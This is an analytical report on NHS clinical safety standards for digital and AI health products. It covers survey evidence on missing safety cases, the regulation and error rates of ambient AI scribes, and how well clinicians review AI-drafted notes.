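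Some of the protocol's authors worked for Corti. The researchers planned 15 to 20 interviews with call handlers, paramedics, managers, IT staff and others about how the AI might change their work, what would give them confidence in its safety and how the service should investigate incidents. They would also write a safety case. For this, they would analyse the hazards of the whole service, turn the results into requirements for the model and its screen display, and then test the system in a simulation, measuring how quickly handlers recognised a cardiac arrest and acted. They also planned to examine whether the system could cope with calls in Welsh, which were too few to provide much training data.

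The project spent most of its two years on data. Rees, Holding and Sujan (2023) explain in *Information governance as a socio-technical process* that the developer needed recordings of Welsh calls to adapt and test the product, but nobody could fully anonymise a voice. Asking distressed callers for consent seemed wrong. The law lets the NHS presume consent when it shares data for a patient's own care, but safety testing doesn't appear to count as care. Negotiations lasted more than 18 months. Neither Corti nor the ambulance service had done this kind of structured safety work before, and both relied on outside experts.

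The team completed its interviews and used them to define where the AI would operate and what the service needed from it. The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* says only that work on the safety case "has started", and lists no finished document. ASSIST is therefore better evidence about the obstacles than about the method. A hospital that wants to test a product on its own patients before go-live may face the same legal question, and should ask it before signing the contract.

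### Explanations in the hazard log

Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes a lighter remedy that keeps the existing documents and adds evidence about how the model reaches its outputs. Some of the techniques estimate how much each input, such as age or blood pressure, contributed to a prediction. Others colour the parts of an image that influenced the result most. Gigiu assigns this evidence to five checkpoints:

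| Checkpoint | What the explanations would provide |
|---|---|
| Finding hazards | Signs that the model relies too much on one input or neglects a group |
| Validation | Checks that individual predictions follow clinical reasoning |
| Clinical evaluation | Tests of whether clinicians understand the explanations |
| Risk control | A record linking the model's behaviour to each control |
| Monitoring after release | Warnings that the model has begun to rely on different inputs |

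In a simulated example, a team analyses a sepsis model and finds that it relies too little on lactate and breathing rate and heavily on age and white blood cell count, so it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The team adds this to the hazard log, retrains the model and repeats the analysis. This is a sensible use of the technique because it turns a vague worry about a "black box" into a specific hazard that the team can test. Nobody has yet tried the framework in a live NHS service, and Gigiu acknowledges that some techniques give different explanations depending on how the analyst runs them.

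The more serious objection is that an explanation may not show whether the output is right. A coloured patch on a scan shows where the model found something, but a doctor still has to decide whether it is a tumour. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Similarly, the citations in the dermatology experiment helped doctors accept good advice but also made bad advice more convincing.

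Gigiu accepts part of this, but says explanations should support tests of performance and bias, not replace them. The proposal is weaker where it expects explanations to reduce automation bias during care. A call handler with a possible cardiac arrest on the line has no time to study an explanation. Explanations are probably more useful as an aid to the supplier's engineers and the CSO than as a control in the hazard log, unless the supplier can show that clinicians catch more errors with them.

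### New requirements or better use of the old ones

The current standards predate today's generative models, and Khozam argues for AI-specific requirements. Khozam wants suppliers to disclose how the AI agents within a product communicate, to run tests designed to provoke failures such as leaving out a new medicine, and to include the results in the safety case. A clinical or digital lead at the trust would review daily reports of the outputs. NHS England also accepts in its 2026 consultation that the standards leave gaps on AI.

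The argument for keeping the existing process is that it prescribes little. DCB0129 already requires the manufacturer to look for hazards in normal use, support its controls with evidence and reassess the product when it changes. It also allows a supplier to report results for women separately or measure how often doctors catch errors. Sujan and colleagues distinguish a safety case, which is based on the risks of a particular product, from systems that treat a product as safe once it meets set technical standards. A safety case can include new kinds of evidence without a new rule. Detailed rules about today's language models might look as dated in 2034 as the 2018 texts do now, whereas guidance such as AMLAS can supply the detail and be updated faster than NHS England can revise a standard.

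This argument is sound in principle, but it depends on people knowing what evidence to ask for. The ambulance service and its supplier both needed outside help, and most CSOs have little training and only a few days a year for each product. A supplier that leaves out results for smaller patient groups may not be asked for them. A short list of compulsory evidence would make the omission obvious. It could include results by patient group, the exact model version, a plan for updates and, wherever the safety case relies on human review, the measured rate at which reviewers catch errors. The methods for producing this evidence could stay in guidance.

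Khozam's provoked-failure tests would fit on such a list, because the supplier can run them once for each version and share the results with every customer. Daily reviews of the output are harder to justify for every product, because each trust would have to find someone to check output that is usually right.

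## How many products in use have the required documents

Nobody monitors compliance with the two standards centrally, so until 2025 there was no national figure for how many products had a safety case. Oskrochi and colleagues produced the first one by sending a freedom of information request to all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards in England. Of the products whose status these organisations could report, 17.3% had safety case reports under both standards and 70.1% had neither. The figures cover all digital products, not just AI, and leave out general practice and social care.

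### How the researchers counted

The researchers sent their requests in February and March 2025 and accepted replies until June. They asked how many health IT systems each organisation used, how many had both a DCB0129 and a DCB0160 safety case report, and how many had only one. *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems* (2025), the Tavistock and Portman trust's published response, reproduces the questions. Central London Community Healthcare, for example, replied in *FOI/25/360* (2025) that it had 48 systems, of which 32 had both reports.

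By June, 204 organisations (85.4%) had replied. At first, 36 of them claimed a legal exemption from answering some or all of the questions, but 13 of those gave at least partial answers after the researchers challenged them. In total, 178 organisations reported using 14,747 products. This figure counts each deployment separately because each trust has to make its own DCB0160 assessment, so a record system used in 50 trusts counts 50 times.

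Some of the totals are rough. The researchers entered "more than 100" as 101, and if an organisation gave no total, they added up its other answers. Ten organisations gave vague totals, which make up 12% of the count.

The true level of compliance may be lower than the survey suggests, although the researchers think bias is unlikely because the law compels public bodies to reply. Of the 239 organisations, 35 never replied and another 25 replied without giving any numbers, which together is a quarter of the total. Some of the 25 said they had no central register of clinical systems, and a trust without a register probably has fewer safety cases on file than one that can easily count them.

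### What the percentages mean

Not every organisation answered every question, so each figure has a different denominator:

| Safety case reports held | Products | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| DCB0129 only | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| DCB0160 only | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

This is why the shares add up to 100.7%. It also means that the study's best-known figure, more than 10,000 products with no documented assurance, is an extrapolation. The organisations reported 5,982 such products, and the researchers applied the 70.1% share to all 14,747 products. They give 10,470, but 70.1% of 14,747 is about 10,340. Their figure of 11,502 products without a DCB0160 safety case is also a projection, although they present it as a fraction of the total.

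The extrapolation assumes that the other 6,211 products resemble the 8,536 with full data. The share with neither report would be 41% if all 6,211 had at least one, and 83% if none did. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but it is much less certain than the published 95% confidence interval of 69.1% to 71.1% implies. That interval was calculated as if products were independent, but products in the same trust share a CSO, a procurement team and a filing system.

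The study also gives two figures for the share of products that are fully assured. The share was 25.6% in the median organisation but only 17.3% across all products. Suppose one trust has 10 products, of which five are fully assured, and another has 400, of which 40 are. The average of their rates, 50% and 10%, is 30%, but only 45 of the 410 products (11%) are fully assured, because most of the products belong to the larger trust. In the survey, one organisation had 671 products, more than three times as many as the 28 care boards combined.

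| | Organisations | Fully assured, median organisation | Fully assured, all products | Neither report, all products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS trusts | 111 | 24.5% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Ambulance trusts | 8 | 26.4% | 30.8% | 53.8% |
| Care boards | 28 | 43.2% | 39.8% | 15.6% |
| **All** | **147** | **25.6%** | **17.3%** | **70.1%** |

The median better reflects a typical organisation's progress, while the pooled figure better reflects how many deployments lack documents. The middle half of organisations had full assurance for between 7.8% and 55.7% of their products. Sixteen organisations had it for none of their products, and 13 had it for all.

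Oskrochi and colleagues take the 13 fully compliant organisations as proof that full compliance is achievable. Eight of them were care boards, which typically use only a handful of products, and the fully compliant trust with the most products had 50. A typical trust has about that many, so the claim is fair for around half of trusts. It is weaker for a trust with several hundred products.

The number of products an organisation reported also depended on what it counted. Totals ranged from none to 1,115, and 21 trusts reported 10 or fewer. One organisation counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). A trust with safety cases for five such systems would score 100% if it counted only those, but 10% if it also counted 45 smaller products without safety cases. A high score can therefore reflect narrow counting, so the survey is a poor basis for ranking trusts.

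### Why the documents were missing

The survey did not ask organisations to explain their figures, but some did. Their reasons fall into three main groups.

Some organisations read the scope of the standards narrowly. One wrote that health IT often means only systems that "directly manage clinical care", such as electronic records or prescribing tools. Others never obtained the manufacturer's documents. One did not ask for DCB0129 evidence during procurement because "suppliers should provide this by default", and did not record whether they had. Another asked, but some suppliers did not understand the standard or had nothing to send. A third group did not routinely review older systems. One trust began clinical safety work only in 2022 and applied it to new systems and upgrades, while another reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when they were developed further.

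Oskrochi and colleagues call these responses "substandard", partly because they consider the definitions clear. This is too harsh on the organisations that read the scope narrowly. The researchers point out that NHS Digital's later guidance is narrower than the original specification, so a trust that followed the official flowchart could reasonably have left out products that the researchers would count. The criticism is much fairer for procurement, because a hospital that expects a document by default has no good excuse for not checking whether it arrived.

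The researchers later analysed these comments more closely and, according to BMJ Group, identified four causes that reinforce one another: poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective assurance processes and the treatment of the CSO role as an extra duty. Some organisations had refused to answer on grounds of crime prevention or health and safety, which the researchers took as a sign that these organisations misunderstood clinical safety. Fear that details of its software would help hackers would be a weak reason for a trust to withhold a total. The researchers acknowledge that brief written comments lack the depth of interviews, so the four causes are plausible explanations rather than measured effects.

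### Old systems

Many hospitals still use software they installed before the standards existed or before they had a CSO. CSOs call the backlog of missing safety cases "legacy debt". The CSO Council issued advice on it in October 2024 and argued that when a system has run for many years without problems, "the scale of clinical risk is likely lower".

The Council still wanted trusts to act. Its recommendations, reported in Digital Health News' *NHS trusts warned that ‘legacy debt’ could pose patient safety risk* (2025), include regular audits and a risk register that senior managers review. Ben Jeeves, the Council's chair, thought complete coverage was unlikely in many cases. He suggested giving each old system a quick risk score and writing full safety cases only for those that stand out. A trust could hardly do more with a few days of CSO time a year for each product.

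Oskrochi and colleagues reply that the risk of these systems is unknown rather than low. They cite faults in national systems that went undetected for years. They say a failure can be *hidden*, meaning that staff can't recognise or investigate it and may blame the resulting harm on another part of the patient's care. It can also be *latent*, meaning that it has no effect until particular conditions trigger it. Staff also under-report software problems because they lack time, fear the consequences or are used to working around them.

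Both arguments are right, but about different faults. Ten years without reported problems are good evidence that an old prescribing system doesn't often print the wrong dose, because pharmacists would have noticed. They are much weaker evidence that a risk calculator isn't giving slightly low scores, because no one at the bedside can see the error and the harm may appear years later in another department.

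Systems can also become more dangerous as they age. In *How yesterday's systems are causing today's clinical safety issues*, the safety leads Dawson, Jeeves and Mullen describe systems that suppliers no longer support and that only one person, or a small group, fully understands. If that person retires, the hospital loses its informal safeguards even though the software hasn't changed. The article also reports that many organisations lack a basic inventory of old clinical systems. Jeeves's quick risk scores depend on an inventory, so a trust without one would have to compile it first.

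The argument from long use is very weak for AI products, because most have been in hospitals for only a few years and a new version of the model may make different mistakes. A missed tumour is also a hidden failure, because the X-ray looks normal to everyone until the patient returns with symptoms.

### What a missing document shows

The survey counted safety case reports and did not measure harm, so it can't show that the 70.1% are dangerous. Pavard (2026) points out in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance* that many manufacturers may have written a DCB0129 safety case that the hospital never requested or didn't keep.

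The researchers estimate that 74.7% of products lacked evidence of DCB0129 assurance, a figure that combines products with neither report and those with only a DCB0160 report. But a manufacturer writes one safety case for all its customers. If 100 trusts use the same record system and 70 have never asked for its safety case, the survey counts 70 missing documents, though the document exists. The 74.7% therefore measures what hospitals have on file, and the share of manufacturers that have done the assurance work could be far higher than a quarter.

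A document is of little use to a hospital that doesn't have a copy, even if the supplier does. For example, a hospital that has never seen the X-ray tool's safety case may not know that safe use depends on someone reading every unflagged image. The missing DCB0160 assessments are harder to excuse because the hospital should have written them itself, so it can't simply have forgotten to request them from a supplier.

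The survey also gives every product equal weight. A system used to prescribe for every inpatient counts the same as an app that one clinic uses twice a week. The researchers had no data on the size or complexity of each product, and acknowledge they couldn't estimate the clinical risk. If a trust had assessed its 10 largest systems and none of its 40 smallest, it would score 20%, but most of its patients' care might depend on assessed products. The largest systems could also be the ones without assessments, since large record systems are often among the oldest.

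People on both sides of this argument have commercial interests in it. Oskrochi works for Grimes's consultancy, Curistica, and also sells CSO services through his own company. According to the paper, its subject is "directly relevant to Curistica's commercial activities". Grimes also holds shares in Tortus AI, and Elliott Roy-Highley is medical director of a digital health company. The fourth author, Sam Shah, declared no conflicts, and the study had no outside funding. Pavard writes for 8fold Governance, which sells suppliers help with the standards and wants hospitals to ask suppliers for less paperwork.

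These interests are a reason to be more cautious about the recommendations, such as more CSOs or fewer assessments, than about the numbers, which the trusts supplied. The researchers did not publish their full dataset because it could embarrass the organisations. But many individual replies should be on trusts' websites, like those from Central London and the Tavistock, so another team could rebuild much of the count.

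### What a document on file shows

Some of the 17.3% with both reports may have poor ones, since Oskrochi and colleagues did not read any of the safety cases. They mention barely altered templates, documents that no one updated after the software changed, and entire safety cases that one organisation took from another without adapting them, but they don't estimate how common these are.

The closest thing to a study of the documents' quality is nearly ten years old. After their workshops in 2016, Habli and colleagues reviewed the safety case reports for 20 national and local systems, including care records, prescribing and bed management. *Exploring the Notion of Hazards for Health IT* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2017) draws on both the workshops and the reports. It found that many of the hazards were too technical, such as "network unavailability", which leaves out what might happen to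 a patient. Others were too vague, such as "wrong prescription", with little about the clinical setting.

They also found that many health organisations adopted the manufacturer's hazard log without making the changes their own setting required. One participant blamed last-minute work by a single clinician, and said the hazards were generic and "often lifted from other documents". Clinicians tended to list problems they had already seen and were less comfortable than engineers with imagining new ones. A clinician working alone could therefore miss the kind of failure that a new product introduces.

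If the hospital with the X-ray tool had copied the supplier's hazard log instead of running its own local test, its safety case would have repeated the supplier's underestimate of missed cancers. The survey would still have counted the product as fully assured. It would have counted the same product as only partly assured at a hospital that had tested it carefully but couldn't find the supplier's report.

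The 2016 review predates the current versions of the standards and the recent wave of AI products, so it can't show how often this happens today. The 2017 paper describes common themes but doesn't count how many of the 20 reports had each fault. Three of its four authors also worked for NHS Digital, which had written some of the reports. No later study seems to have graded a large set of NHS safety cases, so the share of products with two *good* reports is unknown. Among the products in the survey, it can't be higher than 17.3%.

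### No separate count for AI

The follow-up analysis gives slightly higher totals, but it is not a new survey. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* reports replies from 211 of the 239 organisations, seven more than in the original paper, and BMJ Group reports 14,848 products, 101 more. The share of products with no documented assurance was still 70.1%. Nobody has yet repeated the request to see whether compliance has changed since early 2025.

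Neither version separates AI from other software, and there appears to be no public count of AI products with and without safety cases. The government doesn't have a full list of the products. In January 2026, a health minister told Parliament that the government did not know how many AI tools for triage or patient flow were in emergency departments (Ahmed (2026), in *Accident and Emergency Departments*). The Diagnostic Fund study counted the trusts using AI tools, but only within a single programme.

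The share of AI products that are fully assured could be higher or lower than the overall 17.3%. It could be higher because AI products are mostly new, and several trusts apply the standards only to new purchases. It could be lower because a supplier may add an AI feature to a record system the hospital already owns, and the hospital may not realise that the change needs a fresh assessment.

Oskrochi and colleagues warn that bringing generative AI into organisations with such low compliance is "a recipe for potential disaster". Their data show that many trusts have a large backlog of unassessed software, and each new AI product will add to the work a CSO must fit into the same few hours. The data can't show that the AI products themselves lack safety cases.

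A new survey could ask about AI separately, but many trusts might struggle to answer. In July 2025, the Doncaster and Bassetlaw hospital trust refused a detailed request about its AI systems because of the cost (DBTH (2025)). It had no single record of them, so staff would have had to search contracts and question several departments, many of which might not have recorded their systems as "AI". The request also covered data sharing, regulation and patient involvement. A simple request for totals might have succeeded, but the trust would still have had to find out which of its products contained AI.

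## Ambient scribes: use ahead of assurance

An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and often the letter to the patient or GP. The NHS is adopting scribes quickly. For example, NHS Midlands has bought one product, Heidi, for all 1,239 GP practices and 15 acute and community trusts in its region, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals*. Many clinicians were using scribes before the suppliers had shown that they met NHS standards, and NHS England has been trying to catch up since 2025.

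### How speech becomes a note

A phone, laptop or dedicated microphone records the conversation. As the definitions in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* show, several technologies then work in sequence. Software separates the speakers and produces a transcript, and a large language model turns the transcript into a structured note or letter. The clinician should check this draft before it goes into the patient's record. Errors can enter at every step:

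| Step | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the speakers | Wrong attribution | A daughter mentions her own chest pain and the note gives it to her father |
| Turning speech into text | Mishearing | The note names a different drug that sounds similar |
| Summarising | Omission | The letter leaves out the consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription |
| Summarising | Invention | The note tells the patient to continue Prozac, which nobody prescribed or discussed |
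| Summarising | Misread context | The doctor proposes a treatment, then withdraws it, and the note records it as given |
| Filing | Wrong record | The doctor pastes the note into the previous patient's record |

The first and last examples are invented. The drug name, the missing instruction and the Prozac come from cases that Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, collected in 2026. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another case, in which a patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, when the test result read "null demyelination".

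The finished note doesn't show whether the software misheard "null" or the language model dropped it. Some experts also worry about an earlier step in which, according to BMJ's *AI scribes*, the products compress the audio by discarding sound that the software treats as non-essential. An investigator would need the recording and the transcript to find out where the word was lost. But under NHS England's March 2026 advice, summarised in HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches*, organisations can delete both once the clinician has signed off the summary. This protects patients' privacy but destroys the best evidence for an audit. A trust could keep the recordings from a small sample of consultations for longer and tell those patients why.

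Scribes also miss anything that nobody says aloud. *Beyond human ears* gives body language and visible distress as examples. If a surgeon feels a lump but doesn't mention it, the note will omit it, so clinicians have to learn to describe their examinations as they go.

The filing error is the easiest to prevent. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* treats a connection to the electronic patient record as essential, partly because it removes the need to copy and paste.

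### How many notes contain errors

There doesn't appear to be a published error rate for scribes in everyday use in NHS hospitals. The available figures come from other settings and depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 sentences written by one scribe and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. If hallucinations were spread at random, about a quarter of 20-sentence letters would contain at least one. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so fewer letters would be affected but each would contain more errors.

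Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, looked at whole notes. They ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were a mixture of recorded UK general practice, US outpatient appointments and scenarios written for the study. Twelve searches produced 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 were important enough to examine further. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied.

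That range is so wide that a supplier's "error rate" means little unless the buyer knows how the supplier defined an error and who checked for errors. The audit used AI for much of the checking, although two clinicians reviewed samples, and it included no recordings from UK hospitals.

The hospital evidence is thinner. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors tried a scribe in a simulation. They were surprised by how well it handled background noise, but pointed to misspelt medicines, incorrect doses and vague follow-up instructions. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function* tested scribes on surgical cases that one person read aloud. Transcribing one reader is much easier than transcribing a ward round, where several people talk at once, so a good score would not show that a scribe is safe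 on a ward. NHS England also warns that scribes may work less well for patients who have some accents or speech disorders, or who speak English as a second language. A trust therefore needs separate results for these patients.

Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) looked for reliable notes to use as an answer key and found that the clinicians' notes in public datasets differed materially from the transcripts. A fair safety case would compare the scribe with the hospital's existing notes.

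### The 2025 guidance and the warning that followed

NHS England published its first guidance on scribes in April 2025. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) lists the steps NHS England asked organisations to take, including appointing a CSO, identifying the main risks, completing the DCB0160 documents and a data protection assessment, and planning how to evaluate and monitor the product. A UK government press release presented the guidance as a way to "encourage the use of these products" in hospitals and GP surgeries.

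The tone changed within two months. On 9 June 2025, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote to NHS organisations about products that did not meet its standards. He said these were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to extracts in Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. He told organisations to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with their suppliers, as reported in HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). The published extracts don't include the number of products or organisations involved.

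The fullest public summary of the requirements is *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026) by Essex LMC, a local medical committee that represents GPs. A scribe had to have a named CSO, a completed DTAC assessment and several cybersecurity certificates. A scribe that summarised medical information had to be a Class 1 medical device, the lowest risk class, and one that produced diagnoses, management plans, referrals or calculations had to be at least Class 2a. The deploying organisation had to complete its own DCB0160 assessment before anyone used the product.

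Most of this was not new. DCB0160 had been in place for years, and a trust that followed it would have assessed a scribe before switching it on. The letter suggests that many organisations, or individual clinicians acting alone, had not done this. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* now tells clinicians to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before they use it.

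Price-Forbes also warned that trusts, practices or individual clinicians would be liable for using non-compliant products. The warning may have effectively deterred use, but the law is less certain than the letter implied. NHS England's own guidance describes liability for AI products as "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law.

Small organisations could not easily do what the letter asked. SSLMCs, another body representing GPs, called it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own CSO. The practitioner-level training cost £475 and had few places, and many integrated care boards could not yet offer consistent help. Hospitals are better placed because they usually have a CSO already, though that person rarely has much spare time.

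The current version of NHS England's guidance is more specific about what that officer should do. The hospital should obtain the supplier's DCB0129 safety case report and evidence on errors and omissions, ideally from clinicians like its own. It should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Pilots may last up to four months, and a product in a pilot must meet the same standards as any other.

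NHS England planned to publish example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes in early 2026. In May 2026, its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* still listed them among the documents to come during 2026 and 2027. The same page says NHS organisations are "directed to deploy AVT [ambient voice technology] at pace". A shared hazard log would have been most useful before the purchases began, because every hospital that buys a scribe faces the hazards of mishearing, omission and invention.

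### What the supplier registry checks

Price-Forbes called the registry a "tactical response" to the NHS's use of scribes, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. NHS England invited suppliers to apply in October 2025 and published the first list on 16 January 2026. By 8 October 2026, the list included 30 suppliers.

The registry is "self-certified". NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), the notice that invites suppliers to apply, sets out the process. A procurement team called the Hub reviews each application within two weeks:

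| Question about the scribe | What the supplier sends | What the Hub does |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have the required functions? | A video of up to three minutes for each one | Reviews the video and gives feedback |
| Has the supplier done the clinical safety work? | A DTAC assessment and supporting documents | Checks that nothing is missing |
| How accurate is it? | Its own account of accuracy, limits and bias | Checks that nothing is missing |
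| Does it benefit the NHS? | Case studies or reports | Checks that nothing is missing |
| Does it perform as claimed? | A signed declaration | Checks that nothing is missing |

The Hub therefore confirms that a supplier has a safety case but doesn't check its quality. A supplier could submit a hazard log that far underrates the risk of omissions and still join the list. Hub staff don't have to run the scribe on a test consultation, and a supplier can choose its best take for a video.

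NHS England says in *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* that it endorses none of the suppliers and that "all assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation". A busy buyer could still mistake a place on a national list for approval, especially when the Royal College of Physicians describes the registry as "NHS-approved".

Trusts can't always get a supplier's safety documents before they sign a contract. The registry solves this problem, because a trust that wants a scribe can ask the Hub for every listed supplier's documents and compare them before it chooses.

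### What the MHRA changed in July 2026

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which uses nine examples to explain when a scribe is a medical device. This depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown by its instructions, labelling and advertising.

A scribe is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, or drafts a letter or discharge summary, for a clinician to review. The same applies if it suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named during the conversation. It becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests without a clinician's approval. In one example, two scribes work identically, but only one is a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

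This reversed the 2025 letter's position on the most common use, summarising consultations. In June 2025 a scribe that did this had to be a Class 1 medical device, but since July 2026 it has not had to be a medical device. NHS England and the MHRA confirmed the change in a joint letter to trusts, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). A local safety assessment is still required, and products that support diagnosis or treatment are still medical devices.

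Some NHS England documents still imply, contrary to the MHRA's position, that these scribes are medical devices. When NHS England reissued the registry notice on 29 July, it removed Class 1 registration from the list of what suppliers must demonstrate, but the opening paragraph still said that they "must hold" it. NHS England's guidance lists alignment with the MHRA among its latest changes, yet one box says that a scribe using generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device". A trust should follow the MHRA on this point, as it is the regulator, but a procurement manager who read only NHS England's documents could easily reject a scribe for lacking a registration it doesn't need.

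Doctors' groups objected to the change. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) argued that a scribe selects what is important enough to include, so its summary can influence a diagnosis even if the supplier calls it administrative. It also warned that clinicians and trusts would bear more of the responsibility for errors, and that similar products could face different rules because of how their suppliers market them. The MHRA's example of the two identical scribes supports the last point. The industry body techUK welcomed the clarity in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

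The RCP is right that a summary can affect care. If a letter omits a patient's worsening breathlessness, the next doctor may not order a scan. But the old rule offered less protection than it seemed to. Only devices in Class 2a and above need certification from an outside body, so a Class 1 scribe could reach the NHS without an independent check of its accuracy.

The more important loss is in oversight after release. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* explains that the manufacturer of a device must monitor it in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The July notice dropped the registry's request for evidence of that monitoring, along with the Class 1 requirement. The supplier of an ordinary scribe must still answer the registry's questions about performance monitoring, but it no longer has the legal duties of a device manufacturer.

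The change also makes the two NHS standards more important. They clearly cover a scribe that isn't a device, which was less certain for one sold as a standalone device. For most scribes, the safety cases written by the supplier and the hospital are now the main formal assessment of clinical risk before the scribe is used with patients.

### How carefully clinicians check the drafts

Almost every safeguard for scribes depends on the clinician reading the draft. NHS England's guidance requires users to review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. The joint letter of July 2026 makes them responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" it. The MHRA's examples of scribes that are not medical devices are also based on a clinician reviewing the output.

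Evidence on what clinicians do with the drafts is limited, and the best figure from a hospital is Australian. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a 16-week trial in outpatient clinics on the Gold Coast, where clinicians accepted an average of 58% of drafts unchanged. This may be because the drafts were good or because clinicians did not read them closely. The trial also found some invented or incorrect content.

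The error rates from Fox and colleagues show how much this matters, although they come from different consultations. If 28% of the Gold Coast drafts had contained an error, the clinicians could have corrected every one of those and still left 58% of all drafts unedited. If 97% had contained an error, at least 55% of all the notes would have gone into the record with a mistake. A hospital cannot tell from the number of edits which of these cases it is closer to.

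The Healthwatch cases show that some serious errors get past review. Patients often noticed these errors, but that is partly because a patient watchdog hears from patients, so the cases are weak evidence of how often clinicians catch errors first. Still, patients are poorly placed to act as the final check, particularly on letters between doctors that they may never see.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* points out that checking notes for omissions brings back some of the work the scribe was supposed to remove. Checking also relies on memory, and a doctor who writes up notes at the end of a clinic may have seen a dozen patients since the conversation.

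Using a second AI model to check the notes doesn't solve this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight AI checkers on 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct version and one containing a single error, and measured how often they gave the faulty version a lower score. Results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing, where 0.5 is chance. A hospital that relied on such a checker could conclude that its notes were improving while the omissions continued.

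Asking clinicians to audit themselves has a similar weakness. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a US medical group assessed safety by having clinicians check a random selection of their own notes. The group considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined every note. But a clinician who missed an omission the first time may well miss it again, and will remember less of the consultation by the time of the audit.

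Tim Cooper, a GP and the CSO at Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. Training is useful, but emphasising it suits a supplier because it leaves the customer to deal with the product's errors. The MHRA expects device manufacturers to reduce risks through design first and to use warnings last. A scribe's supplier could, for example, link each sentence in the draft note to its source in the transcript, and show any medicine in the transcript that is missing from the note.

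A hospital can also test how well its clinicians review the scribe's drafts before go-live. It could record 20 role-played consultations, remove one important fact from each draft and ask the doctors who took part to check the drafts at the end of a normal clinic. If they found only eight of the 20 omissions, the CSO could not justify listing "clinician reviews the note" as a strong control. The test would take a few hours of staff time, and the hospital could repeat it after a few months, when the doctors have come to trust the scribe.

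### How much time scribes save

The most impressive figures come from a study that NHS England sponsored. Clinicians using a scribe spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, appointments were 8.2% shorter, and A&E staff saw 13.4% more patients per shift. At that rate, a 20-minute appointment would be about a minute and a half shorter. NHS England's page on adopting scribes gives these results without describing how the researchers measured them or whether they checked the notes.

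ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate. It summarises a *JAMA* study that compared clinicians with and without access to a scribe at five US academic health centres. The scribe saved about 13 to 16 minutes in an eight-hour session, or roughly 3%. Clinicians with access saw slightly more patients a week, but the time they spent on records after hours did not change significantly. The study did not assess note quality or patient outcomes.

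Other hospital results are also favourable. Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (November 2026) reported that a pilot in the emergency department at Leeds Teaching Hospitals had helped free up clinicians' time. *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) found that a scribe reduced the burden of documentation at several hospital sites. The study compared the periods before and after the scribe was introduced, so other changes at those sites could explain part of the difference. Patients and staff on the Gold Coast also mostly liked the scribe used there.

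Scribes therefore probably do save time, though perhaps much less than the NHS England figures suggest. If a clinician sees 16 patients in a session, spending one extra minute checking each note would use up the 13 to 16 minutes saved. Hospitals that use the saved time to book more patients will also have more notes to check. An A&E doctor who used to see 15 patients in a shift would see 17 with a 13.4% increase, and so have two more notes to check.

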